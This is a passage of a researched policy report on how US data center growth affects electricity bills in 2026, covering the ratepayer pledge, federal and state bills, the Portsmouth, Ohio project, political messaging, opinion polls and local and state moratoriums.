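The governors promised less than the companies. They agreed to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible" within their positions, according to AARP's *What Gov. McMaster’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Could Mean for Your Electric Bill*. AARP, which represents older Americans, said Governor Henry McMaster's signature could not change electric rates in South Carolina, because the state's Public Service Commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities. Protection would have to come from a law, a commission order, an approved rate or a contract.

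The governors and utilities may be more useful signers of the ratepayer pledge than the technology companies. Jeff Dennis, executive director of the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS in *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* that their support could drive progress at the institutions with authority "to actually give teeth to it". The law firm Perkins Coie expected the pledge to serve as a benchmark when state commissions divide up costs, even for companies that had not signed. A consumer advocate could cite a company's promise against it at a rate hearing.

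All 23 governors were Republicans, so the list leaves out the governor of Virginia, the state with the most data centers. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026).

Virginia is also in PJM, where the pledge is weakest because one capacity price applies to everyone. The administration had tried to deal with that separately in January, when it agreed with governors in the region to bring in more than $15 billion of new power plants through PJM, cap what existing plants can earn in the capacity market, and make data centers pay for generation built on their behalf. By July the White House was complaining that PJM had not put those principles into effect.

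Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that some technology companies that had signed the pledge were opposing a California bill that would require them to keep it.

### Evidence of changed contracts and rates

The White House lists deals in seven states as evidence that the pledge is "already delivering real relief". In Indiana, it says, the utility NiSource will return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years through deals with Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Entergy's agreement with Amazon in Mississippi will bring customers about $2 billion in benefits. In Texas, the developer Crusoe is powering a 900-megawatt campus entirely with its own gas generation and batteries.

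The agreements between utilities and hyperscalers that the White House took credit for may be good deals, but they are poor evidence for the pledge because they all predated it, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. Georgia Power, for example, froze its rates in July 2025, eight months before the first companies signed the pledge.

Some of the new signers also described the pledge as a continuation of their existing practice. In the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), the utility Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking", and Oklahoma Gas & Electric pointed to a large-load tariff it had already proposed. Latitude Media counted 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed such tariffs. The pledge may encourage others to do the same, but its terms largely copy a practice that was already spreading.

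Bills can also rise even when these contracts save customers money. The Michigan utility DTE Energy forecast that its contract with Google would benefit customers by $1.7 billion over 20 years, or $85 million a year on average. In 2026 it asked regulators for a $500 million rate increase, about six times that yearly average. Both figures can be right because the forecast compares rates with what they would have been without Google. DTE also promised not to request another increase until at least 2028 if Google and Oracle both get their data centers running. Across the country, utilities had asked for $18.6 billion in increases by late July, for reasons including storm protection, fuel and ordinary grid repairs.

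Entergy says its agreements with Meta for a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will save other customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years. The utility also wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to Louisiana's Public Service Commission said the plant would mainly serve Meta and raise other customers' rates, while Entergy and Meta say it would meet general growth in demand. If regulators class the plant as serving all customers, households could end up paying for it even if Meta pays everything its contract requires.

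A South Carolina bill would make similar commitments binding. It would forbid utilities to shift a large customer's added costs to other classes of customer. It would also require contracts approved by the commission, financial security, and minimum payments lasting at least 20 years. On August 5, two weeks after McMaster signed the pledge, the bill was still in a House committee.

### Bills to make the promises binding

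Congress took up the subject two weeks after Wright's exchange with Kaptur. The House Subcommittee on Energy's *AI and the Grid* (2026) listed seven bills for a hearing on April 29, including an early version of the Ratepayer Protection Act. The full Energy and Commerce Committee approved the act 52–0 in July, although the data center industry opposed late changes to it, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026).

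The House passed it 417–3 on September 16. Its main sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. All three votes against it came from progressive Democrats. The act sets out a federal standard under which large power customers pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission upgrades they need. But states would only have to consider the standard and could then reject it (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, called it "basically a voluntary structure".

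The act would not compel any state to change a rate, which probably helps explain the lopsided vote. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the act would "largely reinforce" the existing move toward large-load tariffs and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). No further action has been reported since the House passed it.

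The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much broader bill to speed up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure, includes a stronger rule. Heinrich and three other senators introduced it in September, and the Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the bill would require federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own electricity and for any grid upgrades built to serve them. States could use the revenue to reduce other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately. The reporting requirement is modest, but it would let outsiders check claims about who is paying.

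Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years under the bill, or $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate leaves out the higher capacity prices that have added most visibly to electricity bills in PJM.

Wright asked Congress for broad permitting reform at the April hearings, but the bill has divided Democrats. *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that some object to the bill's changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others think they can't get a better deal under a Republican president. Opponents also fear that the bill would speed up the data center boom and lock in the administration's decisions on federal land, according to *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*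 (Lavelle, 2026).

*The Senate's Permitting Bill Is a Handout to Data Centers* (Grimes and Lemon, 2026) criticizes the cost clause. Data centers would pay for their own connections and pay fees if they closed early, it says, but the cost of other new lines would be divided among the customers expected to benefit, based partly on technology companies' own forecasts of their power needs. This is an opinion piece, but the concern is sound because PJM's auctions have already committed customers to pay for capacity for data centers that may never open. The piece also notes that federal regulators could approve a power line after a state had rejected it or taken more than a year to decide. Protecting customers' bills through this law would therefore weaken their say over what companies build near them.

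The bill was still pending in the House on December 1. A few weeks remained in the session, and a government funding deadline was taking up much of Congress's attention.

Federal regulators can do some of this without a new law. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, ordered regional grid operators to revise how they connect data centers and other large customers. The revised rules must include agreements that make each project pay for the infrastructure built to support it. FERC left it to state commissions to prevent costs from shifting among retail customers, including households.

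### The Portsmouth project

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant is a 3,700-acre federal complex in Piketon, in southern Ohio. It opened in 1955 to enrich uranium, and the government is now decommissioning it, according to the construction magazine ENR. In 2025 the Energy Department listed the plant among 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build, Newsday (2026) reported.

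SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans a data center there that could draw ten gigawatts, roughly what 7.5 million homes use. It also plans ten gigawatts of new generation, including 9.2 gigawatts from natural gas. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) said work would begin in 2026 with a first phase on 189 acres. In August OpenAI agreed to lease the data center for ten years and said the first capacity would be available in 2028.

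Private and foreign money is meant to cover most of the cost:

| Part of the project | Who is to pay |
|---|---|
| Data center buildings | SB Energy, which will own them and collect rent from OpenAI |
| Gas plants, about $33 billion | Japan, under its 2025 trade and investment deal with the United States, according to US officials |
| OpenAI's rent and power payments | OpenAI, with a conditional guarantee of up to $105 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia |
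| Cleanup of the uranium plant | The Energy Department, with a contribution from SB Energy |

Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) gives the cost of the gas plants, and Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the terms of the lease and guarantee. Republican senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told a reporter in March that the project was "fully funded", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). He contrasted it with Intel's subsidized chip factories in Ohio, which Intel has delayed by at least five years.

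The largest open question for ratepayers is who will pay for the transmission upgrades. The utility AEP Ohio plans $4.2 billion in upgrades to supply the site by 2029, according to a machine-written news digest, Particle News' *SoftBank's SB Energy to Build 10GW AI Campus at Ohio DOE Site*. SB Energy, OpenAI and AEP Ohio have all signed the pledge, so the project will be a good test of it. Backers say a special data center rate will protect other customers, but utilities usually recover the cost of power lines over decades, and OpenAI's lease runs for ten years. Nvidia's guarantee covers payments owed to SB Energy, so it does not directly protect AEP Ohio's customers if the data center closes or never reaches full size.

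If the plants open on time, the project's own power supply should greatly reduce its effect on PJM's capacity price, but it is less likely to create a large surplus for other customers. If the data center runs at full size with only ten gigawatts of generation beside it, it will need power from the grid whenever a big plant shuts down for repairs. SB Energy has promised "at least" ten gigawatts, so it could build more.

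Wright said the department chose the site because AI projects needed to go to places with skilled workers, a reasonable business climate and energy resources, according to a summary by Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. Using Ohio's gas locally also avoided a long pipeline.

It is harder to establish how neighbors feel about the project, because the reactions on record come mostly from politicians and executives. Moreno presented it as a promise kept to a neglected part of the state. In March, the department predicted 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones, and by August OpenAI was promising 35,000 and 2,500. Particle News mentions opponents who warned about water use but doesn't identify them or give their number. Wright cited Portsmouth to Kaptur as a model, according to the American Public Power Association. Portsmouth is a deal between the government and investors, and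 there is little evidence yet on whether it is a model for winning local consent.

### Which complaints an old industrial site can answer

The complaint about farmland applies least to sites like Portsmouth, because land that the government used for uranium enrichment is unlikely to become a farm. A tenant that helps pay for the cleanup also offers neighbors something that AWS could not offer in Louisa. People who lost jobs when a plant closed may value new ones more than residents of a farming county do. But Axios describes the Portsmouth campus as occupying private land outside the old plant as well as federal property.

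Kaptur had also argued that old sites already have heavy power lines, but the planned upgrades suggest the existing lines are far from sufficient for a ten-gigawatt campus. She had asked for help with old factory districts in her own region, while Portsmouth is in a rural area at the other end of Ohio. The closest thing to the mechanism she wanted may be the EPA's Redevelopment Mapper, an online tool that helps communities and developers evaluate polluted land for industrial reuse.

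Building data centers on old sites does little to address concerns about water or noise, and gas plants add air pollution. Wherever a data center is built, its effect on bills depends on contracts and on whether new power arrives in time. The Energy Department says that leasing federal land "helps fast-track development", but a faster process may worsen one grievance by giving residents fewer of the public hearings at which opponents elsewhere have stopped projects.

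In July the power company NextEra and the investment firm Brookfield announced early plans for another former enrichment plant, at Paducah, Kentucky. But there are too few such sites for all the projects developers are planning. The department's list has only 16, while local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. Most developers will still need land from other owners and, in many places, approval from a county board.

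## How Wright and Trump argued for AI after the hearing

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge had a public relations purpose from the start. When Trump announced it, he said that data centers "need some PR help" because people expect a new one to raise their electricity prices, according to *How to Rebrand Data Centers*, an essay by a supporter of data center construction. In April Wright told Kaptur that the public perception of AI had to change, and he and Trump spent the following months trying to change it. Wright mostly told the industry to respect its opponents and explain itself better, while Trump increasingly attacked them.

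### Wright's appeals from April to September

Wright was blunter about proposals to pause construction than he had been with Kaptur. In an interview on Power & Politics, he said that critics who wanted a moratorium "just never do the math". He argued that electricity prices were steadier in states that built data centers and power plants together than in states where demand was falling. These remarks come from Citizen Portal's *Energy secretary criticizes offshore wind, dismisses moratorium calls on data-center expansion* (2026), a machine-written summary published four days after the hearing. Even if the comparison between states is sound, it addresses only the complaint about bills, and a pause can also give officials time to write rules on noise, water and land.

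On May 7 Wright addressed jobs at the AI+ Expo, a Washington conference whose sponsors include Nvidia, Microsoft and AWS. "Is AI going to be disruptive? Of course," he said, but he expected the positives to be "massively larger than the negatives", according to The National's *AI will be 'disruptive' but promises larger positives, US energy secretary says*. Three days earlier Trump had said that AI would destroy jobs "maybe a little bit" and also create new ones. Wright was more candid, but he was comparing national totals, and a large overall gain is little comfort to someone who loses a job and gets no share of it.

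Wright gave his fullest advice on persuasion on June 30 at a summit held by AWS, which had given up its third campus in Louisa County a year earlier. He urged an audience of technology experts and business leaders to respect the concerns of people who opposed data centers. "There's nothing wrong with them," he said, as Combs reported in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*. He believed they had "just heard one side of the story" and that short, sincere conversations would change their minds. He predicted a grassroots information campaign would eventually "roll over the opposition".

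This remedy was narrower than the one he had offered Kaptur, when he mentioned the pledge and old industrial land as well as better communication. AWS had already tried the narrower approach in Louisa, where residents heard the company's side in person and still said no. That example is not encouraging, though one meeting can't settle whether conversation works in general.

In late September Wright gave a long interview at a summit during New York Climate Week. Heatmap News' *Energy Secretary Chris Wright* (2026) presented it as an explanation of why wind has no place in his "energy dominance" agenda. In April he had called wind and solar "parasites on the system". That position may complicate his appeals for data centers, because some people object less to a data center if it runs on clean energy.

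### Trump's attacks on opponents

Trump first made an economic argument. In July, after New York's governor halted large data centers for a year, he posted that their taxes and jobs "amount to LIQUID GOLD" and would now go to other states. He added that data centers must pay for their own water and power (Griffing, 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*).

By August, Trump was criticizing communities that opposed data centers. In an interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen that aired in full on August 23, he said they were "making a mistake". He also said that data centers were not taking power from the grid because companies were building their own plants, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). Some companies are building plants, but PJM still expects data centers to draw heavily on its grid.

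On August 31 Trump wrote that communities would reject data centers only if they wanted "to end up being backwards and poor". He told those that wanted to be "successful and rich", with much lower taxes and plenty of jobs, to "let Data Reign". He warned that if Americans killed "the Golden Goose" they would have only themselves to blame. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) said that, nine weeks before the midterm elections, he was entering a fight Republicans had been trying hard to escape. Less than two weeks earlier, *GOP urges top AI firms to do something about the toxic image* (Farrell, 2026) had reported that the party wanted top AI companies to repair data centers' reputation.

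Trump's claim about taxes has some support in Louisa County, where supervisors credited data centers for their tax cut in April. His promise of jobs "all over the place" is weaker, because even a very large campus employs only hundreds of people once it is running. Louisa is also a bad example of a community choosing to be poor, because it turned away one campus but kept the revenue from two others.

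Two weeks later Trump called in to a conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put him on speaker. "It's a hoax," Trump said, adding that robots would not take over the world. He then posted that "Radical Left Dumocrats" were behind an "AI Hoax" like their "Global Warming Scam". Heatmap News' *Trump's New Data Center Defense* (2026) treated the hoax claim as his latest argument for data centers, but his remark about robots addresses fears of AI itself, not complaints about water or noise. A Democratic hoax also cannot explain why more than half of Republicans opposed new data centers in their own area that summer.

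Trump was more cautious about a different conspiracy theory, that China was behind the opposition to data centers. In June the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee warned of a Chinese campaign against American data centers, and Rep. Jason Smith of Missouri accused China of funding nonprofits to sow discord over AI. *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) described the same claim spreading within the administration. But Trump denied that China was paying for the movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*. He told reporters that "they do things to us, and we do things to them".

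Others made a broader claim about foreign money. IPI's *Stop Foreign Interests From Stealing America's AI Future* called the opposition a "manufactured" campaign with funding from abroad. An April report by the American Energy Institute said that foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to the movement. A donation from a foreign billionaire is not evidence that a foreign government directs the movement, and funding for national organizations does not show that they created local groups like those in Louisa.

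### The industry's advertising

On the day of the "backwards and poor" post, an industry group called Build American AI announced a gentler campaign of paid advertisements, public education and local organizing. The group said it had about $50 million in cash and would spend millions in several battleground states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It is tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC's backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026).

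Before it turned to data centers, the network launched a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a single national approach to regulating AI, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. Fox News reported that a separate super PAC backed by Meta was expected to spend roughly $65 million. It would be wrong to count the total of these sums as advertising for data centers, because super PACs exist mainly to influence elections.

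Some of Build American AI's ads asked people to help the American industry "beat China" and to give their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. In a social media post, the group also said that "Data centers are not evil" and called them "job providers", as Ecarma (2026) reported in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*. *How to Rebrand Data Centers* advises against that kind of denial, saying that repeating an accusation, even to rebut it, makes people remember it.

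The group's funding may be a bigger handicap than its slogans. It is a type of nonprofit that does not have to disclose who pays for its ads. Transformer found that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, 1% of the cash the group later said it had. In August, SEJ's *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (2026) drew attention to another group that praised data centers without naming its backer. Residents who already resent developers for hiding behind shell companies are unlikely to trust ads from anonymous funders.

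### The case for building quickly

Wright told Kaptur that stopping the development of AI would be "a loss to America". The strongest argument for this is that a data center's noise, traffic and lost farmland affect a few thousand neighbors, while new medicines or cheaper energy from AI could help almost everyone. Each county may therefore have good reason to refuse a project even if the country as a whole would gain from it, and enough refusals could leave the country worse off.

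The hoped-for scientific gains make the stakes high. In a late 2025 interview, Wright stressed AI's role in advancing research, according to Chow's *Why Trump's Energy Secretary Wants Data Centers to Cover the U.S.* He told Congress that the Genesis Mission might help turn cancers into manageable conditions. If AI brings such treatments forward by even a year or two, delay will lead to more deaths. The patients who would benefit can't speak at a zoning hearing, because they live everywhere and most don't yet know they would benefit.

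Economic growth is a more immediate benefit. Fortune (2026) acknowledged in its report on Trump's post that data center spending has become one of the largest forces in the US economy. A broad slowdown in construction could therefore affect places far from any proposed site.

Trump's main national argument is competition with China. He has presented data centers as necessary to win the AI race, according to Fortune (2026), and wrote on August 31 that China "could not be happier" with the movement against them. Some Democrats agree, including Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who made a similar case that day although six in ten likely voters in his state opposed building data centers for AI, The Inquirer (2026) reported. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, compared data centers to highways, without which cars could not have transformed the country. On this view, a country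 can't lead in AI while its towns reject data centers. Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) was more conciliatory, arguing that policymakers and companies have to win public support to keep the lead.

### Replies to that case

Trump himself gave one of the better replies to the argument about China when he said, in the same post that warned of China's delight, that "plenty of other places" wanted data centers. If so, a town that refuses one gives up revenue, but the country only has to build it somewhere else. He had also told Cohen that the United States led China "by a lot". Supporters of the argument could answer that a lead can shrink, that moving a project takes time, and that a refusal matters more once whole states stop approving projects, because developers then have fewer places to go. The argument is therefore stronger against a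 national moratorium than against a county that rejects one campus.

The argument from medicine applies most directly to computers that do scientific work, such as those at the Energy Department's laboratories. A commercial data center may run the same kinds of models for researchers, but it may also use most of its capacity for advertising or entertainment. Residents at a hearing usually can't find out how the capacity will be used, and often they don't know who the tenant will be.

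If data centers are worth as much to the country as their supporters believe, developers should also be able to compensate the neighbors and still profit. The case for building quickly is therefore a fairly good reason to offer communities better terms instead of building on the existing ones.

Many Americans also reject the premise that delay is bad, because they want AI to develop more slowly. The administration has to convince them that falling behind China would be worse than moving too fast, and so far it has not. In a poll described in Power 107's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China*, Trump voters split almost evenly, with 41% saying that competing with China mattered most and 44% saying that the costs were not worth the strain. Harris voters rejected the argument by 63% to 19%. The pollster Mike Noble blamed the industry's messaging. But the administration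 had been making this case prominently, so it is at least as likely that people had heard it and cared more about the costs.

### Whether opponents lack information

Wright's belief that opponents have heard only one side is common in the industry. In *Nvidia exec touts 'significant' data center benefits* (Chalfant, 2026), Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, said that anxiety about AI was not irrational but that data centers did less harm than people thought. He said the industry had "a big mountain to climb in terms of helping people understand that".

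This argument has some merit. Few people claim to know much about data centers, and in June 77% worried that AI would raise their electricity bills, according to a Reuters-Ipsos poll cited in NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'*. That fear may well be mistaken in a region with spare power and a strict contract, but it is correct in PJM, where an honest information campaign would confirm it.

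Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under Biden, gave the opposite explanation. He argued in *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026) that communities refuse data centers because they are being offered bad terms, not because they oppose technology. He wanted governments to require developers to lower their neighbors' bills as a condition of building, which goes well beyond the pledge not to raise them.

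Some of the evidence fully fits neither view. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That difference fell by about half after he accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. This result calls for caution because someone who already dislikes data centers may say that one would make life worse. But if it is roughly right, a developer could resolve every concern about bills and still face residents worried about noise and appearance.

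Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centers like other big industrial projects. Researchers at the University of Virginia later reached a different conclusion from a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but their view of a data center reflected their view of the AI industry as a whole.

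Opinion may have changed between the two studies. In Ansolabehere's survey, respondents were almost evenly split on a nearby data center, and support was only moderately lower than for an e-commerce warehouse. In ITIF's August 2026 poll with Public First, a local warehouse had net support of 21 points, while a data center had net opposition of 20. For land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center. That is discouraging for the plan to build on old industrial sites, which Wright and Kaptur both liked. Support was also lower for data centers that train AI models (31% in favor of building more, 33% opposed) than for those that serve online banking.

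Improving public opinion of AI might not be enough. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* asked 1,000 adults in May what they would do about a proposed local data center. 40% said they would consider signing a petition against it, while fewer than one in ten said they would take any action in support. An advertising campaign that turns opponents into mild supporters could reduce the number of opponents at a hearing, but it probably wouldn't bring many people to speak for the project.

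### What would make a data center acceptable

Offers of local benefits change poll answers much more than arguments about the nation do. In a January poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor, 31% supported and 44% opposed new AI data centers in their community. When the question added a 10% cut in property taxes, 59% supported them and 18% opposed them, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). *Nexus Pulse* (2026), by the consultancy Narrative Strategies, found that about 65% of voters were more supportive of projects that included local hiring or money for infrastructure, and 64% were more supportive of projects that offset electricity costs. More than 80% also responded positively to an ad about local impact. Liking an ad is much easier than accepting a data center, though, and the firm has an interest in showing that messages work.

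*How to Rebrand Data Centers* accepts the same lesson from the industry's side. It values AI for its potential in medicine and for national competitiveness, but concedes that most people's concerns are more local. In Gallup's survey, two-thirds of people who favored a local data center gave local economic benefits as a reason. The essay recommends pairing data center approvals with local tax cuts, as in Loudoun County, Virginia, where the property tax rate fell by about 30% in a decade. Yet Virginia had more opposition groups than any other state in Data Center Watch's first count, so lower taxes have not prevented a backlash there.

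Clean energy raises support for data centers in some studies much more than in others. A February poll by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026) found opponents ahead by 16 points if fossil fuels supplied a data center and supporters ahead by 25 if clean energy did. GoodPower and Data for Progress later ran an experiment in which people judged hypothetical projects with different features. Heatmap News' *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers* (2026) reports that replacing gas with solar did not guarantee local approval and that protecting electricity rates was a much better way to win support. A question that mentions only the source of power overstates its importance to people who also have their bills to think about. Wright's dislike of wind and solar may therefore lose him less support than a failure of the pledge would.

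Researchers at Virginia's National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said it would take more than $1 million, according to the institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Among those earning over $150,000, the median was $50,000. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, about 14% of the average value of the projects that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026. That payment would be enough for only about half of the people who did not already support the data center.

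Shor's result suggests that the real price may be lower. A 10% property tax cut is worth far less than $10,000 a year to most households, yet it produced a large majority. People asked to name a price probably ask for more than they would accept in a definite offer. Some of the 22% may also have meant that they would not sell at all, in which case neither money nor advertising would persuade them.

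In all these tests, the question guarantees the tax cut, the jobs or the steady electric bill, but at a real hearing residents have to decide whether the developer will deliver. A friendly conversation of the kind Wright recommended might help them trust the person making the promise, but a signed contract they can read before the vote would give them a better reason to believe it.

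## Construction pauses and canceled projects since April 2026

Opponents have blocked or delayed dozens more data centers since Wright testified, but construction still reached a record in the first half of 2026. Hundreds of towns and counties adopted pauses or new rules during the year, and New York and Oregon suspended environmental permits for large projects. Most of the pauses came too late to affect the record, because developers generally get their permits long before a data center opens.

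### The spread of local moratoriums

Local moratoriums typically last 45 days to one year, according to Perkins Coie (2026). During that time, officials write rules on matters such as generator noise, substations, construction traffic and who pays for grid improvements.

The best evidence of growth in local data center measures is a single count, the US Data Center Moratorium Tracker. It listed 28 measures in December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, according to *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026). The total includes new regulations as well as moratoriums, so it overstates the number of places where building has stopped.

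Data Center World's June figure of 69 moratoriums matches the tracker's total for April. Deseret News (2026) described all 69 as active, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported 50 active pauses and four permanent bans; the rest included proposals and expired pauses. The figure of 69 was also out of date by June, when the headline of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gave a total of more than 300.

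Later counts vary just as widely. In August, McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) found more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions. A month later, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counted 632 that had paused data centers, using meeting records collected by the data company GatherGov. The counts probably differ in what they include and in how many small towns they cover.

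*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Aton noted that this is awkward for hyperscalers, which would have to lobby hundreds of local governments instead of a few statehouses.

*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several places that paused data center construction before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August after neighboring communities were approached about data centers. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply and adopted a moratorium through 2031, which is long enough to work as a ban for most developers. Totals of blocked projects do not include pauses like these because they did not block a specific project.

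### State bills and governors' orders

State legislatures moved more slowly. Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills, but by mid-July only the Maine and New York bills had reached a governor, and neither governor had signed. Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) reported that a South Dakota committee tabled its state's bill and that Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, opposed any effort to block data centers. As of June 8, a Georgia bill to stop local governments from issuing permits until December 2028 had not advanced past introduction, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

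Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April its legislature approved an 18-month halt on data centers over 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reported that Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* says the project had strong community support. The mill was the kind of old industrial site that Wright and Kaptur had both recommended.

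Governors have done more on their own authority. Lansing counts almost a dozen governors of both parties, not counting New York's, who signed orders restricting data centers or their tax incentives. The orders vary greatly in strength. Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker told his commerce department to stop processing new tax-incentive agreements from July 1, according to *New York and Illinois Move to Pause New Large Data Centers*, from the news digest Particle.news. Stopping new agreements makes building in Illinois more expensive but does not forbid it.

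Data Center Watch reported in its September briefing that Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. The order could matter more than any county moratorium, since developers had announced 371 data centers in the state.

### New York's pause

New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. In early June, Hochul had suggested that such decisions were better left to local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. The legislature still passed its own moratorium that week.

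The order uses the governor's control of state agencies to stop the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits, which require the department's judgment, for any data center capable of using 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement. This study covers the whole industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, rather than those of a single site, and involves a public hearing. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that the pause would last up to one year. But *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says the order itself sets no deadline, so the pause could outlast the year Hochul predicted.

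Hochul said data centers threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources, and that it was "my responsibility to take action and lead", Newsday reported. The order states that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large customers need. It cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting for a grid connection in May, including more than eight gigawatts added in 2025.

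Her office said an order was faster than working through the legislature's bill, which a staff member called complicated. The Responsible Data Center Development Act is stricter in most respects, as Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* and Foley describe it:

| | Executive Order No. 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
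| Length | Until the impact statement is finished | One year |
| Projects not affected | Those with complete state applications before July 14 | Those already under construction |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, medical care, education and some research | Not comparable |
| Other measures | Guidance for towns negotiating benefits with developers | Separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and public hearings before permits |
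| Status on December 2 | In force | Passed but not signed |

The research exemption covers quantum computing, biomedical research and the research consortium Empire AI, according to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. This partly addresses the concern that a pause would delay new medicines, but a commercial data center that rents some of its computers to medical researchers would probably not qualify.

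The order does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary approval from the state can go ahead. A project designed to use 49 megawatts can also go ahead, but the pause would cover it if Hochul signed the 20-megawatt bill.

The industry worried most about other states copying New York. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb that the concern was "the precedent". Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, aimed some of his criticism at the industry, saying things would get "a lot worse" if it did not recognize the problem and start solving it.

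Opponents of the legislature's bill had made more local objections. The Business Council of New York State called the bill's mandates "expansive and unworkable". Ed Nadeau, president of the state's pipe trades association, a union group, objected only to the freeze. "We want these jobs," he said, according to News From The States. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that data centers create few jobs for what they cost.

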